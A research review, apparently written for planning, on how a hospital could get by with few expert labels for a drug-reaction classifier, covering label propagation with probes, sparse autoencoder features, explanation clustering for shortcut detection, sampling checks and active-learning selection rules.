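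Annotators agree on about 63% of HH-RLHF pairs, and Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that their probe is close to the limit set by human consistency. Whether it is depends on why annotators disagree. If they always agree on 26% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, they agree 63% of the time and no probe can match more than 63% of their labels. But they would also agree 63% of the time if every pair had a better response and each annotator had about a 75% chance of choosing it. A perfect probe would then match about 75% of the labels, and one that matched 58–62% would still have much room for improvement.

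The probe was also 5 to 15 points less accurate when it classified a single response as preferred or rejected. Classifying single responses is closer to what a hospital needs, since its notes don't come in pairs. Keeping only the most confident labels barely improved their accuracy.

### What are the propagated labels worth?

Galatolo and Beloucif compared models trained on the 50,000 propagated labels with models trained directly on various numbers of original labels. Another language model, Qwen 2.5 14B, judged which of the two responded better to each of 500 prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the model trained on propagated labels won and lost on HH-RLHF; the rest were ties.

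| Model | vs 500 direct labels | vs 1,000 | vs 2,500 | vs 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 47–29 | 47–41 | 35–56 | 36–57 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38–38 | 33–39 | 30–56 | 26–66 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41–30 | 40–34 | 33–51 | 27–62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34–30 | 36–30 | 30–43 | 27–59 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 28–30 | 29–27 | 15–47 | 13–60 |

When propagation and direct labeling each used 500 expert labels, propagation did better for Qwen 3 14B and Llama 3.2 3B. The differences for the other three models are small enough to be chance. Propagation from 500 labels was still ahead of 1,000 direct labels in four of the five models, often narrowly, but behind 2,500 in all of them. For most of these models, propagating 500 labels is therefore equivalent to using between 1,000 and 2,500 direct labels, or two to five times as many. For Gemma, the equivalent number is probably below 1,000.

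The 100-fold reduction in annotations cited in the paper's conclusion comes from comparing the 500 labels with the 50,000 original labels used in another set of experiments. That multiple would be right only if the two models performed equally well, but with the training method used in the table, the models with propagated labels lost 61–67% of their comparisons with models trained on all 50,000 original labels.

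### Why noisy labels hurt some training methods more

That training method was *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). For each pair, let *m* be the increase in the preferred response's log-probability since training began, minus the increase in the rejected response's. DPO minimises −log σ(β*m*), where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant, set here to 0.1. This loss keeps falling as *m* grows, so training keeps favouring the response labelled as preferred, even when the label is wrong. With a probe that is right 60% of the time, four pairs in ten have the wrong label.

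*IPO*, a variant of DPO, minimises the squared distance between *m* and a fixed target, which is 5 at the same setting. Once *m* reaches the target, training on that pair stops increasing it, which limits the damage from a wrong label. *Label smoothing* gives DPO a similar limit by treating every label as having probability ε of being wrong. The best value of *m* is then ln((1 − ε)/ε)/β, which is about 4 for ε = 0.4 and infinite for ε = 0. In Qwen 3 0.6B, smoothing with ε = 0.4 cut the share of comparisons that DPO lost to the model trained on 50,000 original labels from 63% to 33%. Most of the difference became ties, and wins rose only from 17% to 25%.

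IPO appears to work much better than DPO when propagated labels are compared with original ones. But good results in that comparison can't show that the propagated labels are good if random labels do even better. On HH-RLHF, the IPO models with propagated labels beat those with 50,000 original labels in three of five cases, and Qwen 3 14B won 85% of its comparisons. Galatolo and Beloucif also trained models on random labels, and on Nectar and UltraFeedback these beat the propagated-label models under IPO in all ten cases, usually by a wide margin. On UltraFeedback, for example, Llama 3.2 3B with propagated labels won 2% of its comparisons against the random-label version and lost 92%.

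A possible explanation is that random labels mostly cancel out and leave the model as it was, while IPO at these settings made models worse. That would fit the result for Gemma on HH-RLHF, which lost 68% of comparisons with its earlier version after IPO training on propagated labels, though some of its outputs had also degenerated. The DPO results are better evidence that propagated labels carry information about preferences. Under DPO, propagated labels beat random ones in 13 of 15 cases across the three collections, mostly by modest margins.

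All these comparisons use a model as the judge, which is awkward for a method meant for groups whose preferences models judge badly. Four people checked 250 pairs of responses, split across six comparisons on HH-RLHF. Like the model, they chose DPO with all the original labels over DPO with propagated labels. For IPO in Llama 3.2 3B, however, they chose the version with propagated labels over the one with original labels by 76% to 19%, while the model chose the original by 45% to 34%. They also favored propagated labels over random ones, which the model did not. With perhaps 40 pairs per comparison, the human check is too small to be conclusive, but it makes the IPO results hard to trust in either direction.

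### Sparse autoencoder features as a basis

An ordinary probe has to learn its direction from labels alone, while a sparse autoencoder provides a list of candidate directions. Its encoder, *f* = ReLU(*Wh* + *b*), converts a representation *h* into a long list of feature strengths and sets negative values to zero. Its decoder rebuilds the representation as a weighted sum of fixed directions, *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active at once. If one of the features already represented drug reactions, a few labels might be enough to find it. An expert could also judge the features directly.

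In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging grammar. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on only those features. They compared this with five methods that used the original representation, including ordinary logistic regression and nearest neighbours.

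Their main test simulates choosing a method before seeing the final results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the two choices on new data. With plenty of balanced data, they picked SAE probes on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average AUC.

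They then tried four harder settings in which a short list of meaningful features might help more:

- **Few labels:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Unequal classes:** from 5% to 95% positive.
- **Wrong labels:** up to half of the training labels flipped.
- **Changed inputs:** test cases that differed from the training cases, for example by being in another language.

SAE features gave no consistent gain in any of the settings. In the last two, the researchers couldn't rely on validation data to pick a method, so they compared a single SAE probe with ordinary logistic regression. One feature for mentions of "living room" shows how such features can fail. Its AUC fell from 99% on English text to 64% after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

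An early write-up from the same group, based on about 60 tasks, described an advantage for SAE probes below about 100 training examples. But even below 34 examples, the probes had won only 35% of the comparisons. Those wins are useful only if one can tell in advance which tasks SAE probes will win, and the later test found no average benefit from trying to do so.

Weak comparisons explain some other positive results. *Pooling* combines features from every token in a text, while many ordinary probes use only the last token. On 60 of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues found that pooled SAE probes beat last-token methods 19.6% of the time, while unpooled SAE probes did so 2.2% of the time. When the ordinary probes could also combine tokens, the win rate for pooled SAE probes fell to 8.7%. The same doubt applies to *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant,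 Chen and colleagues, 2025), which reports better results for SAE features on tasks such as detecting toxic text. It summed SAE features over all tokens but compared them with last-token probes and word counts.

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) make a narrower case for SAE features. They used about 1,000 labelled pairs to find 128 features active more often in preferred responses and 128 active more often in rejected ones. They then measured how far each response's representation lay along those 256 directions, and trained a small network on these measurements to score responses. The network picked the better response 94.4%, 90.2% and 93.6% of the time on three collections of preferences about safety and truthfulness. The same network trained on the full representation scored 94.7%, 90.3% and 93.6%, and even random directions gave 88–93%.

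The benefit appeared only when Liu and colleagues used the scores to filter new pairs written by the model they were training. Models trained on pairs filtered with SAE directions scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than those trained on pairs filtered with the full representation. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the new pairs differing from the labelled ones, and to SAE directions being less sensitive to that difference. This lower sensitivity would matter for any pool that differs from its seed set. But the gains are about the size of the sampling error on a test of 1,000 pairs, and they conflict with the poor results that Kantamneni and colleagues found on changed inputs. A hospital with 300 labels therefore has little reason to expect that SAE features would reduce the number of labels it needs.

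### What sets the number of labels

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) compared probes for whether the stakes in a conversation are high, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instructions. Language models wrote between 10 and 590 training conversations for each probe. Reaching half of the possible improvement typically took 22 conversations for the high-stakes and harm probes, but 164 for the instruction-following probe.

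The difference arose mostly because probes for instructions transferred less well between kinds of conversation. Each property covered several kinds, and within one kind, 7 to 11 invented examples (or 9 to 17 real ones) were enough for half of the improvement under all three properties. But a probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation had an AUC of 98% on the other kinds, compared with 80% for instructions. Refusing to answer a harmless question is very different from contradicting a document, although both fail to follow instructions, so the expert had to label examples of each kind.

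As a rule of thumb for planning, Checkervarty suggests multiplying the number of labels needed for one kind by 1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*), where *K* is the number of kinds and *T* is the AUC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. If reaction notes came in eight kinds, such as rashes, bleeding and liver injury, and *T* were 0.75, the multiplier would be 4.5. If one kind needed ten notes, the hospital would need about 45, half of them recording reactions, to get half of the possible improvement. The specialist's random sample has only 15 reaction notes, which is too few even for that.

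The rule was within a factor of two on 12 of 14 test sets with real examples, and on 8 of 13 with invented ones. Its counts leave out the real labelled conversations the researcher used to decide when to stop training each probe: 290 for harm, 404 for instructions and 1,908 for high stakes. Probes trained on real conversations of the right kind reached an AUC of 99% or more, while those trained on invented ones reached only 84–96%, and adding more examples of the same sort did not close the gap.

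**How linearly the model encodes the property** affects how much additional labels can help. If no single direction separates the classes, more labels only give a more precise estimate of a poor direction. A sharper definition of the property can help, as it did for the Othello probes. The encoding can also vary with the type of input. Galatolo and Beloucif's sentiment probes for African languages were 84% accurate for Mozambican Portuguese but only 58–60% for Amharic, which they attribute to its different script. A hospital can check for this limit by plotting accuracy on held-out expert labels as the seed set grows. If the curve levels off at a low value, the hospital needs another layer, another model or a sharper definition rather than more labels from the specialist.

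**Model size.** In Tyagi and Heimersheim's experiments, probes on larger models generally needed fewer positive examples, though some smaller models beat larger ones. In the simplified formula, larger models' longer representations would increase the number of labels needed, so their classes must also be further apart or vary along relatively few dimensions. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives weaker evidence for the same trend. Its probes, trained on 900 examples, predicted whether a model would need a tool, such as a calculator, to solve a task. The AUC was 89% for the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and 93–96% for five larger ones, though the largest model did not have the highest AUC.

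Alignment training on one group's preferences might remove distinctions that matter to another group. Galatolo and Beloucif studied PRISM, a collection of preferences from people of many cultural backgrounds. In models that had only been pretrained, the averages for preferred and rejected responses were clearly separated. In versions also trained to follow instructions and please users, the gap was much smaller or absent. They conclude that alignment had erased the distinction. If so, more labels would not recover it, and an expert with unusual standards should fit her probe to the pretrained version.

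The evidence for erasure is plots of the distance between the averages, and this distance can shrink while the classes remain separable along some other direction. On the three standard collections of preferences, probes did about equally well before and after alignment training. Tsatsos also found that later training rotated the direction between harmless and harmful prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, yet probes fitted to the original models still worked on the later versions without new labels. Their AUC changed by between −1.1 and +2.7 points on the collection that supplied their training prompts. However, alignment training teaches models to recognise harmful requests, so this result does not rule out losses for the less common preferences in PRISM. If both versions of a model are available, the hospital can fit a probe to each with the same 300 labels and compare the probes on notes held back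 from training.

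## Can an expert judge groups of explanations instead of single cases?

A classifier might mark 600 notes as drug reactions for only a handful of reasons. In some notes it might rely on a sentence like "rash two days after starting amoxicillin", and in others on the heading "Allergies and reactions", which one ward's template prints on every page. If software sorted the notes by reason, the specialist could read a few from each group, accept the first reason, reject the second, and apply each verdict to its whole group.

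A verdict on a reason gives less information than a label. Rejecting the heading means that the classifier's labels for that ward are unreliable, not that the notes are negative, since some patients there did have reactions. Researchers have mostly used such verdicts to find and repair bad reasons, and there is much less evidence that the verdicts can replace expert labels.

### Labelled words and graded clusters

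*Learning from Labeled Features Using Generalized Expectation Criteria* (Druck, Mann and McCallum, 2008) describes a way to train a classifier by having people label words instead of documents. A person might say that "puck" indicates hockey rather than baseball, which makes the word a *labelled feature*. Training then penalises the classifier if its average prediction for unlabelled documents containing "puck" is far from an expected share, such as 90% hockey. Such terms in a training objective are called *generalized expectation criteria*.

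*Powergrading* (Basu, Jacobs and Vanderwende, 2013) grouped students' short answers by similarity so that a teacher could grade a whole group with one action. The natural measure of the benefit is the number of answers graded per action. For example, if 700 answers fall into ten groups and the teacher regrades 25 exceptions one by one, the teacher needs 35 actions, an average of 20 answers per action. *Learning Program Embeddings to Propagate Feedback on Student Code* (Piech and colleagues, 2015) used a neural network's representations of students' programs to apply a teacher's comments to similar programs.

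These methods group cases by what they contain. Grouping them by why a model decided as it did requires an explanation of every decision.

### Spectral Relevance Analysis

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to sort such explanations. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's reactions.) The paper compared two image classifiers on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. They were a deep neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises small patches of an image. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses, with average precision of 81.6 and 80.5.

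Their method, *Spectral Relevance Analysis* (SpRAy), has five steps:

1. **Explain each decision.** A technique called layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the classifier's output and passes it back towards the pixels. Each unit *i* receives *R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ, where *z*ᵢⱼ is its contribution to unit *j* in the next layer. The pixels' scores add up to the output and form a *relevance map* of the image.
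2. **Shrink the maps** to the same size, here a grid of 20 by 20.
3. **Link similar maps.** Each map gets a link to its few nearest neighbours, as in the graphs used for label spreading.
4. **Look for separate groups.** Let *W* hold the links and let the diagonal matrix *D* hold each map's number of links. If every map *i* has some number *f*ᵢ, then *f*ᵀ(*D* − *W*)*f* is the sum of (*f*ᵢ − *f*ⱼ)² over all links, which is zero only when linked maps share the same number. The matrix *D* − *W* therefore has one zero eigenvalue for each disconnected group. Real groups are loosely connected, so the signal is a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.
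5. **Inspect.** A person looks at examples from each group and decides whether the reason is acceptable.

For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse photographs fell into four groups. In one, it relied on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other signs of a riding competition. In the remaining two, which differed only in whether the photograph was upright or wide, it relied on a copyright tag near the bottom edge. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried this tag, and nobody had noticed it in years of using the collection as a benchmark. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier classified the picture as a horse. Cutting out the tag made almost no difference to the neural network.

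Clustering the photographs would not have revealed any of this, because they formed a single connected cloud, and so did the neural network's relevance maps for them. But the network had its own shortcut for recognising aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues had made images square by repeating the border pixels to fill the margins, and the network had learned to associate plain blue margins with aeroplanes. They missed this when they looked through relevance maps for all 20 classes by hand, and found it only when SpRAy showed that the aeroplane maps split into distinct groups.

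### From 20 classes to 1,000

Someone still had to examine the eigenvalues of each class. That is impractical for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and more than a million images. Anders, Weber and colleagues automated this step in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019). They scored each class by how far apart its groups of explanations are, relative to the spread within each group, so that a person can start with the highest-scoring classes. The shortcuts they found included watermarks on garbage trucks, mannequin heads in photographs of stoles, and a grey border around mountain bikes.

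To check the ranking, they examined the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest and 63 chosen at random. A high score was a strong sign of a shortcut, but a few of the lowest-scoring classes had one too. They also ran a controlled test with ten models trained on handwritten digits. For each model, they coloured a fifth of the images of a different digit. The model trained with coloured 8s often mistook other coloured digits for 8s, but its explanations did not split into groups.

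The ranking can't replace the person's judgment either. For swimming trunks, the two groups ranked most distinct were good photographs of trunks, and the group showing the shortcut, bare male torsos, ranked third.

Once a person has rejected a group, its members become labelled examples of the shortcut. Anders and colleagues used them to fit a feature direction *v*, scaled to length 1, and then replaced each representation *h* with (*I* − *vv*ᵀ)*h* + *vv*ᵀ*z*, where *z* is the average representation of images without the shortcut. This gives every image the same position along *v*, so the shortcut can no longer affect the output through that direction. If *v* captures the shortcut, rejecting one group corrects the model on every image, including those nobody has inspected. In a related experiment that retrained the network, the direction for a coloured pattern on ocarinas (a kind of flute)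 apparently failed to capture the pattern, and the network kept using part of it.

Anders and colleagues also tested whether representations alone would be enough. They put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane images in a training set and searched the representations for outliers. The search found the patched images barely better than chance. When they put the patch on images of other objects and mislabelled those as aeroplanes, the same search found them perfectly. Outlier detection can therefore catch a planted trigger with wrong labels, but it is much worse at finding a shortcut that appears only on correctly labelled cases.

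### Verdicts on features

Sparse autoencoders provide another way to group cases, since each feature is active on only some of them. The features have shown little benefit as inputs to probes, but a person can also read them and reject some. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced SHIFT, a method for doing this. Software lists the features that most affect a classifier's accuracy, a person judges whether each is relevant to the task, and the software sets the rejected features to zero. Retraining the classifier afterwards is optional.

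The researchers tested SHIFT on short professional biographies. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every label right by learning gender. They trained a linear classifier on the representations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. They found 67 influential features, looked at the texts that activated each one most strongly, and judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated language.

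The table gives accuracy in percent. The gender column would be 50 if there were no dependence on gender. The last column shows the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
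| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

With retraining, 67 judgments worked almost as well as labelled examples of male nurses and female professors would have. The same approach failed with individual neurons because the researchers could rarely tell what one represented.

A forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, objected that the task was too easy. An ordinary probe trained on biographies with the pronouns and gendered titles deleted got 93.7% overall and 89.2% in the worst group. Switching off just ten features directly after the model's word embeddings gave 85.6%, so the experiment required little more than spotting particular words. One reply accepted this and added that SHIFT might fail wherever deleting words fails. It also pointed out that SHIFT can reveal a shortcut nobody has noticed, whereas deleting the right words requires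 already knowing the shortcut. The hospital would have this advantage too, since the specialist could have the "Allergies and reactions" heading removed from the notes only if she already knew about it.

Later studies provide little evidence about the value of human verdicts. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the person with a language model, and scores with and without the model's verdicts correlated at 0.81. The verdicts seem to have made only a modest difference, but the software had already chosen the features using information about the unwanted signal. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) raised worst-group accuracy on the biographies from 76.0% to 88.5% with specialised SAEs, but it also chose the features using labelled data instead of human judgment. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) matched or slightly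 exceeded SHIFT with fewer features, so a person would have fewer verdicts to give.

### From concepts back to cases

Removing a concept may not remove its influence, because other concepts can carry the same information. Removal can also leave a classifier with too little information if it relied heavily on that concept. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) addresses both problems by turning a verdict on a concept into labels on individual cases. It studies image classifiers that first score an image for concepts such as "beach" or "hooked seabird beak", then predict the class from those scores alone.

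After a person has marked the unwanted concepts, their method, CBDebug, proceeds in four steps:

1. Score every training image for each unwanted concept. A single verdict on "beach" becomes a number on every image that says how strongly "beach" is present.
2. Make a copy of the data with the class labels shuffled, so that beaches no longer predict seabirds. Train a second classifier to tell shuffled data from real data, and give each image the weight η/(1 − η), where η is the estimated probability that its class and concept scores came from the shuffled copy.
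3. Mix pictures of unwanted concepts into the images with low weights, most of which fit the shortcut.
4. Retrain on the weighted images.

Suppose half of the hospital's training notes record a reaction, and the template heading appears on 80% of the notes with a reaction and 20% of the notes without one. Reaction notes with the heading make up 40% of the real data but 25% of the shuffled data, so each gets a weight of 25/40, or 0.625. Reaction notes without the heading make up 10% of the real data and 25% of the shuffled data, so each gets a weight of 2.5. After weighting, the heading is equally common among notes with and without a reaction, so the classifier gains nothing by using it.

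Six users tried CBDebug on two image collections with known shortcuts and two types of model. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Collection and model | Original | Concepts removed | Removed, then ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, PIP-Net | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 79.4 |
| MetaShift, PIP-Net | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
| Waterbirds, Post-hoc CBM | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 51.9 |
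| MetaShift, Post-hoc CBM | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 |

CBDebug improved on the original by 4.8 to 26.1 points. Removal alone made the second type of model much worse, probably because it started with only 10 to 30 concepts. The largest gain is the least certain, because results across the six sessions had a standard deviation of 16 points.

These experiments didn't need experts, because almost anyone can recognize a beach or a beak. The experiment closest to expert work used skin-lesion images, but Enouen and Galhotra had a language model judge the concepts. CBDebug raised the AUC on these images from 39% to 58%, which is only slightly better than guessing.

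In *Attribution Analysis-based Concept Alignment*, Chai, Qi and colleagues also relied on non-expert crowd workers, who looked at 240 images of indoor scenes and named the object that had misled a classifier and the one it should have used. An image generator then produced new training pictures containing the right objects. Adding 1,500 selected pictures raised accuracy from 86.75% to 89.92%, while adding 2,000 without selection lowered it to 85.25%.

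### How many members should the expert check?

Suppose the specialist draws *k* notes at random from a large group and finds that all of them record a reaction. If a share *q* of the group does not, she had a probability of (1 − *q*)ᵏ of seeing no exception. Setting this to 5% gives the highest share compatible with what she saw, at 95% confidence:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

With five notes, *q* is 45%, so nearly half of the group may have the wrong label even though every note she read agreed. With 30 notes, the limit falls to about 10%. Lowering it to 5% takes 59 notes, and lowering it to 1% takes 299, almost her whole budget of 300.

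Checking notes from several groups limits the overall error rate more tightly than the error rate in any one group. If the expert reads five notes in each of 20 equally large groups and all 100 match their group's label, at most about 3% of all the notes in those groups are wrong, at the same confidence level. Any single group could still be 45% wrong. She would know that the propagated labels are mostly right without knowing which groups to trust.

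Agreement among sampled notes is least informative in groups labelled "no reaction". If 5% of the notes in a group of 2,000 record a reaction, the same share as in the hospital overall, a random sample of five notes will contain no reactions 77% of the time, and a sample of 30 will contain none 21% of the time. The group would then appear to have no reactions, although it contains 100 of the hospital's 500.

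The formula also assumes a random draw, which the tools described here don't provide. SHIFT users look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and PIP-Net users saw the ten image patches that matched each concept best. The best matches can all agree even when the rest of the group is mixed. To apply the formula, a hospital has to draw notes at random from the whole group.

### When explanations mislead

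An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what drove the model's output. Different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same output. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a neural network as it learned the video game Breakout, where digging a tunnel through the side of a brick wall is a good strategy. Relevance maps gave the tunnel more weight as training went on. Maps from another common method, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, gave it none. The two methods would therefore have produced different groups from the same decisions. Anders and colleagues also cite work showing that someone can alter a model so that its maps show almost anything while its predictions stay the same.

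The best way to check an explanation is to change the input, as with the copyright tag. If deleting the "Allergies and reactions" heading leaves the classifier's scores unchanged, the explanation based on the heading was wrong.

An explanation can also be accurate as far as it goes but leave most of the model's performance unexplained. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, faithfulness has a narrower meaning, the share of the model's performance that the explanation accounts for:

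(*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

Here *m*(*M*) is the full model's performance, *m*(*C*) is its performance when only the explained components work normally, and *m*(∅) is its performance when none do. For one grammatical task, the researchers limited the explanation to 86 components so that people could annotate all of them, and the explanation scored 0.21. An expert could approve every component in such an explanation even if most of the model's performance depended on components outside it.

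Even a faithful group can contain more than one reason. The same researchers automatically grouped thousands of Pythia-70M's predictions by the model's internal activity. In one group, the model continued a sequence, such as by predicting 4 after 3. The group seemed to involve a single mechanism, but on closer analysis the researchers found general features for counting up alongside narrow ones that recognised a particular repeated pattern. An expert who judged the group from a few examples would have given both kinds of feature the same verdict, although they could behave differently on new text.

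Grouping by explanation has a further limit that better explanations would not remove. A classifier may mark two notes as reactions because both mention a rash after amoxicillin, even though one patient's rash was caused by the drug and the other's by a virus. If the classifier ignores the test results that would distinguish them, its explanations for the two notes will be nearly the same, and both will be in the same group. The specialist can discover the difference only by reading individual notes.

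## Which cases should the expert label?

So far the specialist's 300 notes have been a random sample containing about 15 reactions. She could find more by using a model to choose which notes to read. Suppose she reads 100 random notes, finds five reactions, fits the simplified probe described earlier, and then labels the 200 unread notes with the highest scores. With so few examples the probe is poor (its AUC is about 72%), but about 48 of those 200 notes would still record a reaction, for a total of about 53.

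The 300 notes then overstate how common reactions are, since 53 in 300 is 18% and the true share is 5%. Only the 100 random notes give a direct estimate, and five in 100 is compatible with anything from 2% to 11%. (Ma and Candès's weighting method avoids this problem.) The high-scoring notes will also resemble the first five, so if those were all rashes, she will mostly find more rashes. *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models* (2026) gives a similar warning about initial labelled sets that over-represent some classes.

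### Selection rules

Reading the top of the list is good for finding reactions, but it isn't necessarily the best way to train a classifier, which is the aim of most research on active learning.

**Uncertainty sampling** goes back to a 1994 paper by Lewis and Gale on text classifiers. The software trains a classifier on the labels so far, asks the expert about the cases on which the classifier is least sure, and retrains. With two possible labels, those are the cases with a predicted probability closest to one half. With more labels, there are several ways to measure doubt:

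- *Least confidence* picks the case whose most probable label has the lowest probability.
- *Margin* picks the case with the smallest gap between its two most probable labels.
- *Entropy* picks the case with the highest −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over the labels.

Margin, confidence and entropy can rank notes differently. Suppose the specialist sorts notes into definite, possible and no reaction. A note with probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1% has a smaller margin than one with 40%, 30% and 30%, but the second note has lower confidence and higher entropy.

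**Coverage** rules spread the labels over the space of representations without using the classifier. The *core-set* method repeatedly picks the case farthest from its nearest labelled case, which tends to select outliers such as a note in another language. *ProbCover* draws a circle of fixed radius around every case and picks the one whose circle contains the most cases not yet covered.

*TypiClust*, from Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, looks for cases that are typical as well as spread out. It defines typicality as the inverse of the average distance to a case's *K* nearest neighbours (they used *K* = 20):

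Typicality(*x*) = ( (1/*K*) Σ ‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖ )⁻¹

To choose *B* new cases when *L* already have labels, the method divides all the cases into *L* + *B* clusters, takes the *B* largest clusters that contain no labeled cases, and picks the most typical case in each. The clustering matters because the most typical cases overall are often near-copies of one another.

**Combined rules** weigh doubt against coverage. Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024), in *Uncertainty Herding*, choose the set of cases *S* that maximises

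(1/*N*) Σₙ *U*(*x*ₙ) · max *k*(*x*ₙ, *x*′), with the maximum over *x*′ in *S*

Here *U* is the classifier's uncertainty about a case and *k* is a similarity that fades with distance, as in the graph methods. A labelled case gets credit for every uncertain case near it. With few labels, the method adjusts the classifier's probabilities to match its actual accuracy. This makes *U* nearly the same everywhere, so the method chooses cases mainly for their coverage. As labels accumulate, it shrinks the distance over which *k* fades until each case covers little but itself, and it then chooses mainly the cases the classifier is most uncertain about.

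### The cold start

That switch is a response to the *cold start*, the problem of choosing cases when there are few or no labels to train a classifier on. Hacohen and colleagues argue that the best rule reverses as the labeling budget grows. In their simplest example, 80% of cases lie in an easy region, where the error falls as e^(−*m*) with *m* labels, and 20% lie in a hard region, where each label is a tenth as effective. The first labels reduce error more in the easy region because it holds most of the errors. After about five labels, so few errors remain there that further labels help more in the hard region.

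Their experiments on photographs fit this account. With one to ten labels per class in each round, the uncertainty rules did no better than random choice, while TypiClust did much better. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a method that also learned from unlabelled images reached 93.2% accuracy with labels for ten images chosen by TypiClust, an improvement of 39.4% over random selection.

Early on, the hardest cases are the wrong ones to label, and the failure of uncertainty sampling at this stage is not due only to a barely trained classifier's poor uncertainty estimates. Hacohen and colleagues tested this by measuring uncertainty with a network trained on every label in the collection. Choosing the cases with the highest uncertainty under this network gave even worse results than ordinary uncertainty sampling.

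Nobody has a reliable way to tell in advance when a labeling budget stops being small. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited for Your Specific Problem and Budget* (Hacohen and Weinshall, 2023) proposed a test, but Bae and colleagues got inconsistent answers when they tried to reproduce it. *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (Machnio, Nielsen and Ghazi, 2026) identified after the fact when the best strategy changed. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, choosing typical images worked best at first, choosing for coverage worked best from about 6,700 labels, and choosing by uncertainty worked best from about 37,900. With representations from a pretrained model, these changes came at 700 and 11,000 labels. On a collection of skin lesions, they came at 7,000 and 10,000.

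By any of these figures, 300 labels is a small budget, so the hospital should prefer typical notes to uncertain ones. But typical notes may not include more reactions. TypiClust picked roughly equal numbers from each class of photograph because the clusters matched the classes. It also did best on a version of CIFAR-10 with unequal classes, but drug reactions are likely to form clusters much less readily than kinds of object do. If the hospital's notes cluster by ward, the 300 most typical ones may contain 15 reactions or fewer.

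### Tests against random choice

*No Free Lunch in Active Learning* (Rauch, Wirth and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test to the hospital's situation. It compares selection rules on ten text classification tasks, using a simple linear classifier trained on fixed text embeddings from seven language models. For choosing the first batch, TypiClust performed best most often up to about 250 to 300 labels, after which random choice was competitive. The core-set method was consistently worse than random.

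The gain was large for sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories but marginal for a yes-or-no task, even with only 50 labels. The advantage of a good first batch usually disappeared within five to ten further rounds. In those later rounds, margin sampling was the best rule in more than 35% of cases, while entropy and a combined rule called BADGE were each best in about 20%. Margin sampling did very well on easy tasks but was rarely the best rule on hard ones.

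Random choice does even better against other rules on medical images. In *MedCAL-Bench*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025) used 14 pretrained models to represent the images and tested seven rules for choosing which to label. Each rule chose its images in a single batch, with no earlier labels. They then trained a separate network on the chosen images. The table summarises their three classification tasks, with accuracy in percent averaged over three budgets. Grouping the pretrained models into three families gives 21 combinations of family and rule.

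| Images | Share labelled | Random choice | Worst and best of 21 | Number that beat random | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, 7 classes | 1–3% | 71.2 | 69.3–71.6 | 4 | 88.5 |
| Breast ultrasound, 2 classes | 5–15% | 79.4 | 75.4–84.0 | 17 | 94.9 |
| Chest X-rays for pneumonia, 2 classes | 1–3% | 89.0 | 82.2–90.9 | 9 | 96.2 |

Careful selection usually helped only on breast ultrasound, and those scores are noisy because the collection has just 800 images. The best combination was different each time, and a hospital could not know beforehand which to use. Models pretrained on medical images were no better than general ones for choosing cases.

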